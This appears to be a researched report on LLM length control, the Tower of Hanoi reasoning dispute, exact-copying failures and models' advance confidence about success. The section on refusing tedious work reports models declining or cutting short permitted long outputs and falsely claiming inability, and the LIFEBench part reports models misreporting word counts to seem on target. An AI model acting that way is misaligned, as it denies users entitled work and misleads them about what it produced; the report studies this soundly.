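When a user asks for a 2,000-word text, the model has to keep track of length as it writes. It can only estimate how much it has written unless the text includes numbering or a countdown.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on this. They took 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, which ranged from answering questions to writing stories. Each task came with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese), and with three kinds of instruction: exactly this length, at most this length, or at least this length. For exact lengths, they first worked out the deviation d, which is the difference between the actual and requested lengths divided by the requested length. The score was then

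100 × e^(5d) if the reply was too short, or 100 × e^(−2d) if it was too long.

Zhang and colleagues penalise short replies more heavily than long ones because a user can cut a long text more easily than extend a short one. A reply 10% too short scores 61, and one 10% too long scores 82.

Most models did poorly on exact lengths. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best average score, 75, and missed the target by 13% on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 61, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60, and the other 23 models scored lower. GPT-4o missed by 31% on average. The models did much better on maximum lengths, which any short reply satisfies. Nineteen of the 26 scored above 90 on maximum lengths, but only six did on minimum lengths.

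Accuracy depended heavily on the requested length. Up to 128 words, o3-mini always scored above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70 while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81 to 37. At 4,096 and 8,192 words, no model scored consistently above 40. A single reply that was 18% too short would score 40. For 21 of the models, scores also fell when the text to be continued was longer.

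Models seldom fell short because of their output limits. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly the most a model could write if that was less. Even among the longest tenth of replies, only seven models consistently reached the target. Of those that fell short, Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models reached their output limits. The rest stopped well before theirs, so a model's documented limit does not show how much it will write.

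Zhang and colleagues also had each model add a word count to the end of its text. The models tended to write too much for short targets and underreport the count, and to write too little for long targets and overreport it. Both reporting errors make a reply look closer to the requested length than it is. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested number regardless of how much it had written. A user who asks for a word count as a check may therefore get back only the number they requested.

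Reasoning helped a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would draft the text in its reasoning, count the words and revise. This partly worked for short texts but failed for longer ones, as expected from how models count. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores do not describe current models.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A model that gives up on a long task may be unable to do it or may simply have stopped. In 2025 researchers argued over which explained some results from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on several puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. That puzzle starts with a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, on one of three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ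 − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length, though no single move gets much harder to work out.

The models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the small puzzles, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and soon solved none. Giving them the algorithm did not help. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a basic limit in carrying out exact steps.

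In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test did not separate reasoning from typing out the answer. A Twitter user who repeated the experiment had seen a model stop with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A scoring program counts that as a failure to solve the puzzle.

The output limit can explain only some of the failures. At about ten tokens a move, n disks need 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks take 40,950 tokens, which fits in the 64,000 that Apple allowed, and thirteen take 81,910, which does not. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which take only 2,550. Lawsen first put the limit at about seven disks, by assuming that a model would write out the full list again at every step of its reasoning. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the failures come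 well before the real limit, and argues instead that models stop too soon because they misjudge how much they can write.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the errors come too early to be explained by models choosing to save space. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it usually came within the first 100 or so of 1,023. This is a good answer, but it may not cover every case. They analysed only replies in the requested format, which could have excluded some replies in which a model declined to write the list.

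Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would take about 330,000. This small test showed that the models could state the method, while Apple had asked whether they could carry it out. Still, the program is the better reply for a user who needs the moves.

A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), removed the output limit as a factor by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last had ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble at four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth without end.

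Yet the same model, Gemini, reliably solved another puzzle that Apple had used, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. It did so for 100 pairs in up to 200 moves, so a long list of moves is evidently not enough to make a model fail. Some of Apple's own river puzzles had no solution, as Lawsen pointed out, and the revised paper left them out.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went to the other extreme and used a separate call for every move. They solved the puzzle for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move they threw out replies that showed signs of trouble, such as a broken format, and kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

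pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A model that gets 99% of moves right would, on average, make its first error after about 100 moves. With a lead of four votes, its chance of error per move falls to about one in 100 million, and it would finish the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent.

Voting on each move can fail when some moves are much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave four newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the solution strategy and compared asking for all the moves in one long reply with asking for one move per call. One move per call generally worked better. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was never above 8% on any move, which is low enough for voting to work. A puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers takes far fewer moves, but a few of them are hard. At larger sizes, o4-mini and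 GPT-5.2 got those moves wrong more than half the time, so adding votes only confirms the wrong move.

GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. On larger puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé asked it to complete as many moves as it could, let it decide where to stop and say so, and then restarted it from there. It did better this way than when it had to finish in one reply or make one move at a time.

The output limit therefore explains little of Apple's original result. The models sometimes stopped early, but they also made mistakes well within the limit, and even when each reply was short.

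### Refusing tedious work that fits

Other tasks provide better evidence of models refusing work they could do. In *The refusal problem in large language models*, a post from the month after Apple's paper, the programmer Sean Goedecke described asking GPT-4o to list the numbers from 0 to 1,000 with the number of letters in each one's French name. The model replied that this was too much output, or offered a few representative cases. But it would do ten or twenty, and he could eventually get the whole list by replying "continue".

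Goedecke concluded that Apple had mistaken unwillingness for inability. His example is convincing for his own task, since "continue" gives the model no help with French. It is less convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where Gemini still failed when working in short steps. He also did not count the tokens. French number names are long, and a thousand lines of them may have come close to GPT-4o's output limit for one reply, in which case the model's objection was partly right.

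Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they chose their longest standard target, 8,192 words, to fit within every model's output limit. At that length, more than 10% of replies on average were refusals or were deliberately cut short, and some falsely stated that the model could not write that much. Such replies were much rarer for targets of up to 4,096 words.

Why models do this is less clear. Goedecke suggested three possible reasons: training data contains little long, repetitive text, human raters may mark such text down, or a model trained on human writing responds as a bored person would. Zhang and colleagues found refusals even in a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Human ratings therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though they may make the behavior worse.

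Goedecke expected developers to fix the problem by the end of 2025, since coding tools often need to write long stretches of routine text. Feiglin and colleagues tested models mostly from that year and still found wide differences. When given a very large target length, GPT-5 declined 10% of the time and the small Qwen3-4B declined 82% of the time.

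## Why exact copying breaks down

When a model is asked to copy a text, every character of the answer is already in the prompt, but leading models still make mistakes. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models for exact copies of strings that took up a small part of their context windows. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all failed on a substantial share of the strings.

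### What the models had to copy

One task used strings that were 128 to 4,095 characters long and contained only two distinct symbols. In some, about 95% of the characters were a's and the rest were b's. Wen and colleagues built the others by starting with one symbol and repeatedly replacing the string with two copies of itself separated by a random symbol. For example, 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. The resulting strings have many long stretches that occur several times with small differences around them.

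The other task was closer to real work. The model received 200 to 500 readings from a simulated instrument, such as one tracking a pendulum, and had to return the same numbers as a Python list. The readings repeated exactly every 2 to 10 values, so each list was one short cycle written out at least 20 times. The task was therefore partly a test of counting, because a model could copy every cycle correctly and still fail by writing one too many.

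Every model became less accurate as the strings grew longer, and accuracy often fell well below 50%. Formatting explains little of this, because the scoring for the lists and the a's and b's compared only the numbers or letters.

These results mostly describe copying with little or no reasoning. Wen and colleagues switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini, but they give no reasoning setting for GPT-5.5 or Claude. They also capped replies for the strings of a's and b's at four tokens per symbol plus 128, so a model that reasoned at length could have reached the limit before finishing its copy. More reasoning might help, but a model that checks its copy by writing the string out again can make the same kinds of errors.

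### How a model loses its place

There are two natural ways to copy a string. A model can copy by position, writing the 40th symbol by looking up the 40th symbol of the original. It can also copy by context, where it takes the last few symbols it has written, finds the same symbols in the original, and writes the symbol that follows them. Researchers call the attention components that copy by context "induction heads".

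Copying by position always gives the right symbol, but it is difficult for most models. If the string has n symbols, the original of each symbol is n places back, plus the few tokens between the string and its copy. That distance is a little over 50 for a short string and over 3,000 for a long one. Most models represent position with a method called RoPE, which encodes how far apart two tokens are. This makes looking back a fixed distance, such as five tokens, easier to learn than looking back a distance that changes with every prompt.

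Copying by context works for strings of any length, but fails when stretches repeat. Suppose a model copies abbaabbb by looking up the last three letters it has written to find the next one. After writing abb, it finds two matches in the original, the first followed by a and the second by b. If it follows the second match, it writes b and stops with only abbb copied, because it has reached the end of the original.

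The opposite mistake can happen at the eighth letter. If the model has correctly written abbaabb but then follows the earlier match, it writes a and continues from there, producing abbaabbaabbb. This adds four letters, the same number that the first mistake removed. Dai and Fan's two models made the same kind of error when they dropped or duplicated whole blocks of identical items. Matching on the last four letters instead of three would fix this example, but a long table can repeat stretches of hundreds of characters.

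Wen and colleagues think that models mix the two methods. They trained a small model on strings of up to 100 symbols and examined its attention on a string it copied wrongly. Some attention went to the fixed markers around the string, which can serve as reference points for position, and some followed matching context. In the last layer, attention fell on the right symbol but also, at regular intervals, on wrong symbols nearby. The pattern that relied on the markers broke down on strings longer than any in training.

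A model with one layer and a standard position encoding provably cannot copy all strings of up to five symbols drawn from an alphabet of two, whereas two layers can be enough for much longer strings. Large models have dozens of layers, so they should have the capacity to copy by position, but training apparently leads them to a different method. The evidence from attention covers only small models, so the explanation for commercial models rests on their behavior.

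The best behavioural evidence comes from a test by Wen and colleagues that varied how repetitive a string was while keeping its length at 1,000 letters. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 letters to fill the string, then flipped each letter with a probability p between 2% and 30%. If a block has m letters, a share (1 − p)ᵐ of the blocks survives unchanged. For four-letter blocks, that share is 92% when p is 2% and 32% when p is 25%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately as more blocks survived, at every block length.

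The strings were all the same length, so length cannot explain this result. But the test does not show where in the copies the errors were. It is also hard to tell when to stop copying a highly repetitive string, so some failures may have come from stopping before or after 1,000 letters rather than from jumping to the wrong block.

A model asked to copy ordinary prose may also paraphrase it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes separate attention heads for copying exact tokens and for copying meanings. With 32 of the token-copying heads switched off, Llama 2 7B began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. Under the same condition, one model rewrote code in an equivalent form. Switching off the heads caused this effect, so the experiment does not show how often models paraphrase in normal use, but it shows how a copy can keep a text's meaning while losing its wording.

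### Giving each token a row and a column

Wen and colleagues propose a different way to represent position, called 2D-RoPE. Each token gets a row number, which goes up by one at every line break, and a column number, which counts tokens since the last line break. If the copy is on the line after the original, its 40th token sits below the original's 40th token, apart from a fixed column shift. The model only has to learn to attend one row up, whatever the length of the string.

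With this change, one-layer models trained on strings of up to 100 symbols copied strings up to 1,000 times as long without error. Wen and colleagues then trained general language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 200,000 copying examples of up to about 1,000 tokens. The largest models copied strings of unevenly mixed symbols with this accuracy:

| Length of string (tokens) | Standard RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
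|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

The two models scored about the same on common-sense benchmarks. But the gain depended on scale. With 730 million parameters and less training text, the 2D model scored only 12.8% at 4,000 tokens and 0% at 8,000.

Training on copying does not seem to be enough on its own. Qwen3-8B, which uses standard RoPE, still failed after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. But the 1.4-billion-parameter model is tiny by commercial standards, and the method needs a line break between the original and the copy. A variant that learns its own grid worked without the line break, in even smaller models. Both versions would presumably help less when the copy adds text of varying length between the items, because the columns would no longer line up.

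### Copying passages out of documents

Models also make copying errors in text with little repetition. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, built a benchmark from contracts, scientific papers, Python code and made-up private keys (long strings of random characters). The model received a document and an instruction, and had to return the requested passage exactly. Any difference counted as an error, except stray blank lines and, for code, uniform shifts in indentation.

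The table below gives the share of perfect answers. CopyGen is a method of Zhang and colleagues that controls copying while the model writes.

| Passage | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with CopyGen | Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 56.0% | 16.3% | 34.8% | 96.5% |
| Scientific text | 77.2% | 77.2% | 86.2% | 94.5% |
| Code | 97.4% | 80.4% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
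| Random keys | 99.2% | 67.2% | 90.4% | 90.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly copied 248 of 250 random keys, the purest test of copying here. The same model often failed on the repetitive strings used by Wen and colleagues. The lengths and settings may have differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that repetition causes a strong model more trouble than copying itself.

The contract scores measure more than copying, because the model also had to find the right clauses, decide where each one ended and put them into a structured format. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16% to 96%, which suggests that most of its failures came from misjudging what the answer should contain or look like, rather than from an inability to copy.

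Zhang and colleagues describe several types of error. A model may make a mistake in the middle of a passage, as when one wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" inside a random key. It may also copy past the end of the passage or stop too soon, as when a model asked for a full laboratory procedure returned only the first sentence. Knowing where to stop is a large part of the problem. A rule that always copied the longest matching stretch from the source scored zero on both contracts and keys, even though it copied the characters mechanically.

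The errors occur when the next source token and its strongest rival have nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the margin between these scores and found that it was usually wide for correctly copied tokens. In a typical slip, the right token scored just below a rival. In a typical overrun, the passage should already have ended, but the next source token still scored just above its rivals.

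CopyGen intervenes at those points. Once at least the last five tokens of the reply match the source, a small trained component determines whether to continue copying, and another proposes how many tokens to copy. The model scores the proposed tokens one by one, and a third component raises or lowers each token's margin. CopyGen then outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one whose adjusted margin is not positive.

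Across three small models, CopyGen raised the average share of perfect answers from 51.9% to 70.3%. It also made the models about 15 times as fast, since they could output many tokens at once. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from adjusting the margins. Without that step, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 77.0% to 60.5%, almost exactly its score without CopyGen.

The adjustment does not always carry over to new material. When Zhang and colleagues trained CopyGen only on scientific text and code, Qwen3-8B did no better on contracts than before. CopyGen also needs the model's internal scores, so a provider could add it to a product but an ordinary user could not.

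### Copying numbers into code

Programmers often ask a model to put a list of values into a program. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight models on this task in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They gave the models 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers of 28 digits each and asked for Python code that assigned every number to its own variable.

Of the 2,200 runs with 100 numbers, 909 contained every number. None of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers did. The average run contained 63% of the numbers when there were 100, 16% when there were 300, and 7% when there were 500. More than half of the runs with 500 numbers contained no correct numbers.

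A limit on output may have caused part of this apparent sudden collapse in the ability to copy. The best run on 300 numbers contained 269 of them, and the best run on 500 contained 271. Both came from gpt-oss-120b, which had copied 100 numbers perfectly in every run. Because it stopped near 270 both times, it probably hit a limit. The model's documented output limit is far higher, so the software serving it probably imposed a lower one. Haque and colleagues also suspected truncation but had no record of output lengths to confirm it.

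An output limit does not explain the runs without a single correct number, in which the model wrote something that resembled code but contained none of the data. Some models' results varied widely between runs. Given 300 numbers, gpt-oss-20b's median run contained 214 of them, but a quarter of its runs contained none.

The scoring was also more lenient than it sounds. It checked only whether each number appeared as text in the code, so it would have missed duplicates, extra numbers and changes of order. A model can make the same kinds of error when it copies data into a tool call.

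### How small errors add up

If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it copies n tokens perfectly with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per token and 1,000 tokens, that is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A model that errs on one token in a thousand would copy a 1,000-token text perfectly only 37% of the time. For 100 tokens the figure is 90%, and for 10,000 it is about one in 22,000. To copy 1,000 tokens perfectly 99% of the time, the model could make only about one error per 100,000 tokens. Exact copying is this demanding because later tokens cannot repair an earlier mistake under exact match, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states formally.

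The calculation shows why even a very low error rate can be too high. Its predictions are often wrong, though, because it assumes that every token is equally risky and that errors are independent.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy and that a small share, perhaps 5% to 10%, accounts for most of the risk. Uneven risk alone changes little. If 990 tokens are always copied correctly and the other ten each have a 10% chance of error, the average accuracy is still 99.9%, and the chance of a perfect copy is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. It matters more how fast the number of risky tokens grows as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that it grows more slowly than the text does, so long outputs are more likely to be correct than the formula predicts.

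That argument combines other people's results and is not itself a measurement. It also applies better to ordinary writing than to copying. A synonym that would be harmless in an essay makes an exact copy wrong, and each new row in a repetitive table may add another point where the model can lose its place.

The assumption of independence introduces more error into the prediction, and it can be checked against Haque and colleagues' results for lists of 100 numbers. If each number had an independent chance q of appearing in the code, a share q¹⁰⁰ of the runs should be perfect.

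| Model | Numbers copied | Perfect runs predicted | Perfect runs observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 72% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 73% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 7% | 94.5% |

The formula does reasonably well for Llama 3.3 70B, whose imperfect runs were missing about one number each. It is far off for DeepSeek-R1 70B, which copied the whole list in 19 runs out of 20 but left out nearly half of it, on average, in the rest.

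Errors also cluster in longer work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit a document and then reverse the edit, ten times. By the end, the three best models had lost or damaged about a quarter of the content. Across all models, about 80% of the damage came from single rounds with drops of at least ten percentage points, while other rounds went almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no drop that large in 62% of its runs. Editing involves much more than copying, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a plain copy fails, but the errors cluster in the same way.

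Average accuracy can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is at producing complete lists. DeepSeek-R1 70B had the lowest average accuracy of the three models in the table, but it produced a complete list far more often than Llama 3.3 70B. Someone who needs complete lists needs to know how often a model produces one at the required length, and the only way to find out is to test it directly.

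### Why a nearly right copy is hard to notice

Wrong copies often pass the checks people actually make. When the model in the earlier example turned abbaabbb into abbb, the copy still began and ended like the original, and every stretch of three letters in it also appeared in the original. A table that has lost forty rows from the middle can look just as good to someone who compares only the first and last few rows, because the missing rows leave no gap.

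Spot checks do not help much. If one number in a copied list of 500 is wrong, checking 20 at random will find it 4% of the time. Checking all 500 takes about as much patience as copying them, which is the work the user wanted to avoid.

A program with a copying error usually still runs. Haque and colleagues give the example of an allowlist, a list of what a system should permit. One missing entry changes the policy without causing an error message, because Python cannot detect the omission.

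Better models may make errors that are harder to see. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the strongest models mostly altered it. A user may notice that a document has become shorter, but is much less likely to notice one wrong quantity in an ingredient list of the right length.

The text also doesn't show the narrow probability margins that accompany copying errors. A token that was barely more likely than the closest alternative looks the same as one that was far more likely. But the user has the original, so running a program to compare the two texts would quickly reveal any errors.

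### Copying from the prompt and recalling from training

When a user asks for the first chapter of *The Great Gatsby* without including the text in the prompt, the model has to recall it from its parameters. Even a model that is good at copying may fail because it never learned the passage well enough in training.

Larger models can recall more text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that the share of *The Great Gatsby* one could extract word for word from Llama 2 rose from about 1% for the model with 7 billion parameters to 21% for the one with 70 billion. Exact matching missed some recalled passages. In one case, the model's version didn't match because it fixed a typo in the reference text. The same fix would be an error if an editor pasted in a misprinted passage and asked for an exact copy.

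Both processes can contribute to the same output. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) examines small models that repeat the user's prompt instead of answering it. The prompts that triggered this were likely to overlap partly with the training data, but induction heads were the main cause. Switching off the attention heads that copied most strongly greatly reduced the repetition in every model.

Reciting text from memory and copying it from the prompt also raise different legal and safety questions. A model that recites a book from memory may give the user a copyrighted work they did not already have, so a provider may want it to decline even when it could recite the text correctly. That concern is weaker when the user has supplied the text, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that copies well can also reproduce passwords, private details or copyrighted text from the prompt.

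A model's refusal to recite a text is weak evidence of how well it can copy. In tests by Feiglin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet declined most requests for the full text of public-domain works, while GPT-5 declined very few. Concern about copyright or length could explain the difference, and neither model's refusal rate predicts what it would do with a table the user pasted in.

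## Whether models can tell in advance that they will fail

A model that loses count at 90 items could still handle a list of 300 well if it predicted that it was likely to fail, because it could then warn the user or run a program instead. This requires good advance confidence, which is the model's estimate of its chance of success before it tries a task. Most studies of confidence collect the estimate after the model has answered, when it can look at what it wrote. The smaller literature on advance confidence mostly concerns programming and exam questions.

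### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. A well-calibrated model completes about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of completing. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher confidence to tasks the model will complete than to tasks it will fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

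A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that a model gives these estimates before counting ten lists (the figures are invented):

| Items in the list | Advance confidence | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | right |
| 35 | 96% | right |
| 50 | 95% | right |
| 65 | 93% | wrong |
| 80 | 92% | right |
| 95 | 90% | wrong |
| 110 | 88% | wrong |
| 125 | 85% | wrong |
| 140 | 83% | wrong |
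| 155 | 80% | wrong |

The average estimate is 90%, but the model counts only four of the ten lists correctly, so it is overconfident by 50 percentage points. Yet its estimates rank the lists almost perfectly. Pairing each of the four right answers with each of the six wrong ones gives 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher estimate in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96.

A model that gave every list a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated on these ten and have an AUROC of 0.5. It would be less useful than the overconfident model, because no cut-off could separate its correct lists from its errors. A developer who knew how the overconfident model behaves could have it warn whenever its confidence fell below 91%, which would catch five of the six errors with no false warnings.

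Some studies also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A lower score is better. The overconfident model scores 0.45 here and the constant 40% estimate scores 0.24, so a better Brier score does not always mean a more useful estimate.

### Predicting success at coding

The most direct tests of advance confidence are the three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). The first used 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem, warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", and asked for the probability that it would succeed in one attempt. The model attempted the task separately. The researchers switched reasoning off because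 a reasoning model could have solved the whole problem in its hidden working before giving the estimate.

Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, but most were better than chance at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at telling these tasks apart. In the Claude family, however, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and the ability to tell the tasks apart seemed to improve, though most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

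In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who received nine offers in a row to write programs. For each offer, it gave a probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned one dollar for a correct program and lost one dollar for an incorrect one. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the prompt, so it could learn from them.

For these offers, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They arranged the tasks in 512 sequences of nine, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks (2⁹ = 512). A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average. One that could always tell the two kinds of task apart would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

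The models differed widely in what they learned. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. No model lost its overconfidence completely. After failing half of their tasks, they all still predicted success more than half the time.

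The models that earned more had barely improved at telling the tasks apart. They profited from a ranking they already had by becoming more selective. Being selective would also work with the ten lists above. Under the contract's terms, accepting all ten would lose two dollars, while accepting only those above 91% would earn three.

The models had help learning this, because the instructions told them that failing after accepting a contract meant they had been overconfident. Every model had also solved the same easy tasks and failed the same hard ones, so a model could have chosen well with only a general sense of what is hard for language models.

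Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on their estimates. A contract with probability p of success has an expected profit of

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1),

so someone who cared only about average profit would accept anything above 50%. The models set the bar higher, which means that they were averse to risk. A model that has broken even so far and accepts only above 80% behaves as though losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. At any given level of profit, though, the models kept fairly consistently to one threshold, and it correctly predicted nearly all of their decisions.

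On this basis, Barkan and colleagues call the decisions approximately rational given the estimates. Their test is lenient, because they fitted the thresholds to the decisions, so a model could pass with any degree of caution. The result still gives some reason to think that a model's stated confidence reflects whatever guides its choices. The poor decisions came mostly from estimates that were too high.

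The third experiment tracked the models' estimates during longer tasks. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to fix real software bugs in 499 tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. Each model estimated its chance of eventual success after every call, and again after submitting its fix.

As they worked through each task, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident and only GPT-4o became much less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Only four of the ten models could distinguish their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first call. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks where they went on to succeed, which helped at first, but it also rose slowly on tasks where they failed. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

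The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and every task was a coding task.

### Newer models

Newer models are also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of the model attempted each task. Another estimated the chance of success, either beforehand, when it could read the code but not run it, or afterwards, when it could also see the proposed fix.

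| Model | Actual success | Predicted afterwards | AUROC beforehand | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. All three models were slightly better at predicting which tasks would fail before seeing the fix than after, although with 100 tasks this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible fix raises a model's confidence. In one case, the model first estimated 45% and correctly identified the main risk, a setting whose exact name was hard to know. After it saw a sensible-looking fix, the estimate rose to 82%, but the fix failed. A wrong but plausible answer, such as a count of 197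 for a list of 297 items, could raise a model's confidence in the same way.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when a task was a quarter done to 17% when it was three-quarters done, but the drop was about as large when the model succeeded as when it failed.

This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct from outside the model. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's later estimates with a simple curve fitted to its results. This reduced the typical gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. But the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so they still distinguish poorly between tasks the model will complete and tasks it will fail.

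*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A single example proves little, but one would expect identical estimates if both models based them on the task rather than on their own ability.

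Waiting for a model to notice trouble may not help either. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined long tasks that include difficult web searches. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, but the success rate was 31%. Confidence became a good predictor of success only near the end.

### Predicting features of a reply

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether 15 models could predict features of their own replies other than whether they would succeed, using three tests where guessing would score 50%.

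In the association test, a model listed five words it associated with a given word. In a separate session, it had to identify which words on another list had been among its five. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. All the models selected far too many words.

In the refusal test, a model predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some dangerous. It then received the request in a new session, and in a third session judged whether its reply had been an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions matched these judgments only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. These errors resemble false warnings, although they concern willingness rather than ability.

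The difficulty test is closer to this report's subject. The model ranked four exam questions, shown with their answers, from easiest to hardest for itself. Questions it got wrong counted as harder than questions it got right. Between questions with the same result, the one on which it used more tokens counted as harder. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%. Reasoning models (68.3%) did no better than models without reasoning (68.7%).

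That test measures how well models predict length more than how well they predict success. The models with reasoning answered 88% of the questions correctly and those without answered 80%, so only about a fifth to a third of random pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer. In the other pairs, the order depended on the number of tokens. A score of 70% therefore suggests that large models can partly predict which of their replies will be longer. This ability would help with requests that might exceed an output limit.

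Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a question that it would probably get wrong, together with the right answer. A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France, with the explanation that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one about the exact value of the gravitational constant. Nearly all the models answered their own questions correctly. The task was difficult because a model that can supply the right answer can usually repeat it, but none of the responses included an objection that the task might be impossible.

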